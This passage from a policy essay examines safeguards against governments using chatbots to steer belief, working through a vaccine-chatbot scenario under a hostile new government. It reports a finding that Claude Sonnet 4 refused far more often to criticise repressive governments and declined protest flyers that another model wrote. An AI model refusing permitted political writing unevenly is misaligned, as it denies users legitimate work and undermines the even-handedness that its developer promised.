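Designers can also offer choice inside a single product. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing several characters side by side, each with a different viewpoint or kind of expertise, instead of one confident answer. Hardly anyone has tested this with real users, according to the paper. This design could easily mislead people about vaccines, for example by pairing a doctor with a campaigner who blames vaccines for autism, which would make a settled question look open. Pairing the doctor with a parent worried about the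 cost might be useful.

Leaving a chatbot helps only if users can switch to another. Ball and Hackemann recommend competition between models as a defence against censorship. The Oversight Board's results support this, since Grok 4 Fast wrote the protest flyers that Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write. But a government can remove the alternatives. Ball and Hackemann note that in 2023 China blocked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.

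Competing chatbots may also share a bias because developers trained them on similar text or built them on the same model. And people don't always choose the more honest chatbot. Ghosh and colleagues cite research by Cheng and colleagues (2026) in which users trusted and preferred chatbots that agreed with them too readily. A parent who distrusts vaccines might therefore leave an accurate health chatbot for one that agrees with them. Health agencies have to accept that risk if they want people to be free to leave an inaccurate chatbot.

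### Narrow scope and an expiry date

A law can limit a chatbot to named subjects and end the programme on a fixed date. Officials then can't add subjects on their own, and parliament has to review the programme before it can continue. Vought's memorandum on AI purchasing has an expiry date, but the office that wrote it can extend it.

Legislatures can also renew a law too easily. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act with 16 surveillance powers that were due to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. By then agencies depended on the powers, and legislators had to worry about being blamed for the next attack. Legislators would be less afraid to let a vaccine chatbot expire, but its staff and suppliers would still lobby to keep it.

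An expiry date also lets a government that dislikes vaccines end the programme by doing nothing. The narrow scope is a smaller drawback, because if a new disease appeared, the health agency might have to wait for a vote before its chatbot could discuss it, unless the law covered all vaccines that the expert panel had approved.

### What companies promise

Companies' published rules apply in every country where they operate, unlike national laws. OpenAI, for example, commits to not steering users with an agenda, and the autumn 2025 version of its Model Spec also rules out using its models for large-scale manipulation or to undermine people's autonomy. OpenAI promises that in its own consumer products, adapting a model to a place or a user won't override the more important rules. But that promise has an exception for complying with the law, which would include a law that mandates an ideology.

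Anthropic's constitution, the document it uses to shape Claude's values, has similar aims. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. On contested political questions, it should give balanced information and generally keep its opinions to itself. Business customers can change the political defaults within limits, and the constitution doesn't cover some specialised models, so a specialised model sold to a government might lack these protections.

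A chatbot's behavior can also differ from its developer's stated rules. The Oversight Board quotes Anthropic's aim to "train Claude to be politically even-handed", yet it found that Claude Sonnet 4 was far more likely to refuse to criticize repressive governments than others. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 treated the two groups more alike, refusing 24% of requests about restrictive places and 23% of those about permissive ones. Neither result shows that a company deliberately broke its promise. Outsiders could notice the gap between Claude's answers and Anthropic's aim only because Anthropic had published a standard to compare them with.

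Owners can rewrite these rules at any time, and users have no vote. The rules place little burden on health agencies, since both companies let customers give a chatbot a purpose. An agency would mainly have to stop calling a persuasive chatbot neutral.

### A vaccine chatbot under a new government

Suppose a democracy's health ministry launches a chatbot to encourage childhood vaccination. A line at the top of every chat states the chatbot's purpose and reminds parents that they can leave. Universities, doctors' organisations and parliament each choose a third of an expert panel, which approves everything in the chatbot's library. The last approved text stays in use until the panel changes it. By law, the chatbot may discuss only vaccines, and the programme ends after five years unless parliament renews it.

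The ministry publishes the system prompt and every change to it, and two universities audit the answers. Companies must publish the government requests they receive. The constitution forbids the state from making private chatbots adopt official views.

A party that distrusts vaccines then wins an election. It has a majority in parliament but too few votes to change the constitution, and the courts and the press are still free. The new government wants the chatbot to cast doubt on vaccines and promote patriotism, and wants private chatbots to follow the same rules. In the table, "delays" means the safeguard holds until the government passes a new law or finds another supplier.

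| Safeguard | Reversing the vaccine message | Adding patriotic content | Extending the rules to private chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional bar on compulsion | No effect | No effect | Stops |
| Independent expert panel | Delays | Delays | No effect |
| Ban on covert publicity | No effect | Exposes, if the source is hidden | Exposes, if the source is hidden |
| Published target and system prompt | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes |
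| Outside audits | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes |
| Published government requests | No effect | No effect | Exposes |
| Easy way out | Users can avoid it | Users can avoid it | No effect |
| Competing providers | Users can avoid it | Users can avoid it | No effect once all must comply |
| Narrow scope and expiry date | No effect | Delays | Delays |
| Companies' own rules | May delay | Little effect | No effect against a law |

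The health minister tells the panel to approve a statement that vaccines may cause autism. The panel refuses, the minister dismisses its members, and a doctors' organisation that had chosen some of them sues. If the courts take as long as they did over ACIP, the case lasts about nine months. Parents keep getting the old answers during that time because the last approved text stays in use. American law had no such rule, so the new ACIP members' votes took effect while the case went on.

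The model's supplier might cause a further delay. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 usually wouldn't argue for a false theory even when told to, but the ministry could switch to a more compliant model.

Parliament then abolishes the panel, and the message changes. None of the safeguards prevents this, and arguably none should, because voters chose the government and a panel that no one could overrule would have too much power over official advice. But the government has had to pass a law in public, and reporters can print the old and new instructions side by side. The law that set up the chatbot could also require the ministry to remove the panel's name from the chatbot once the panel is abolished, so that parents wouldn't think the same experts were still in charge.

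The government could also switch the chatbot off. The NIH ended its grant for the animated HPV character early. The safeguards in the table make the chatbot harder to misuse, but none of them would force a ministry to keep paying for a programme it disliked.

The ministry would probably add patriotic content gradually. It might begin with "good citizens vaccinate", which it could defend as a statement about vaccines. A panel that approves only claims it can check against evidence would reject the slogan, and a court could tell fairly easily that a lesson on national heroes fell outside the law's scope. The government could still launch a separate patriotic chatbot under its own name, so the scope limit can do little more than keep politics out of the medical advice parents come for.

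The constitutional bar matters most when the government turns to private chatbots. If it passes a law requiring every provider to answer vaccine questions from the ministry's rewritten library, a court can strike the law down. Officials might then phone the companies instead and hint that those that adopt the library will do better in the next round of public contracts. A court would have no order to examine, and the calls would appear in the register only if the companies reported them. A provider that sells nothing to the state has the least reason to give in, so competition protects better against this kind of pressure than against a law that binds everyone.

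### Without free courts or a free press

If the government also controlled the judges, officials could ignore the bar on compulsion, the expert panel's protection from dismissal and the limits on scope, just as Russian officials can ignore their constitution's ban on a compulsory ideology. Expiry dates would offer little protection if parliament renewed whatever the government wanted. A ban on covert publicity would need an auditor whom the government couldn't dismiss or ignore.

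Published prompts, audits and registers of requests may work without judges, but only if people are free to read them and complain. Otherwise, a ministry could publish one prompt and use another, and auditors who noticed would have nowhere to report it. Exposure also doesn't always embarrass a government. China openly publishes its rule on core socialist values and its testing standards, so publicity alone does little to weaken the mandate.

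Ways to avoid a chatbot that steers belief depend less on institutions than other safeguards do. People can stop using a chatbot without a court's approval, and those in a country that blocks foreign chatbots can sometimes reach them through software that disguises their location. A model that someone has already downloaded will keep working offline, whatever the government later orders its developer to do. But it will also keep any belief target its developer trained into it, and it will lack information about vaccines approved after its training ended unless someone supplies it.
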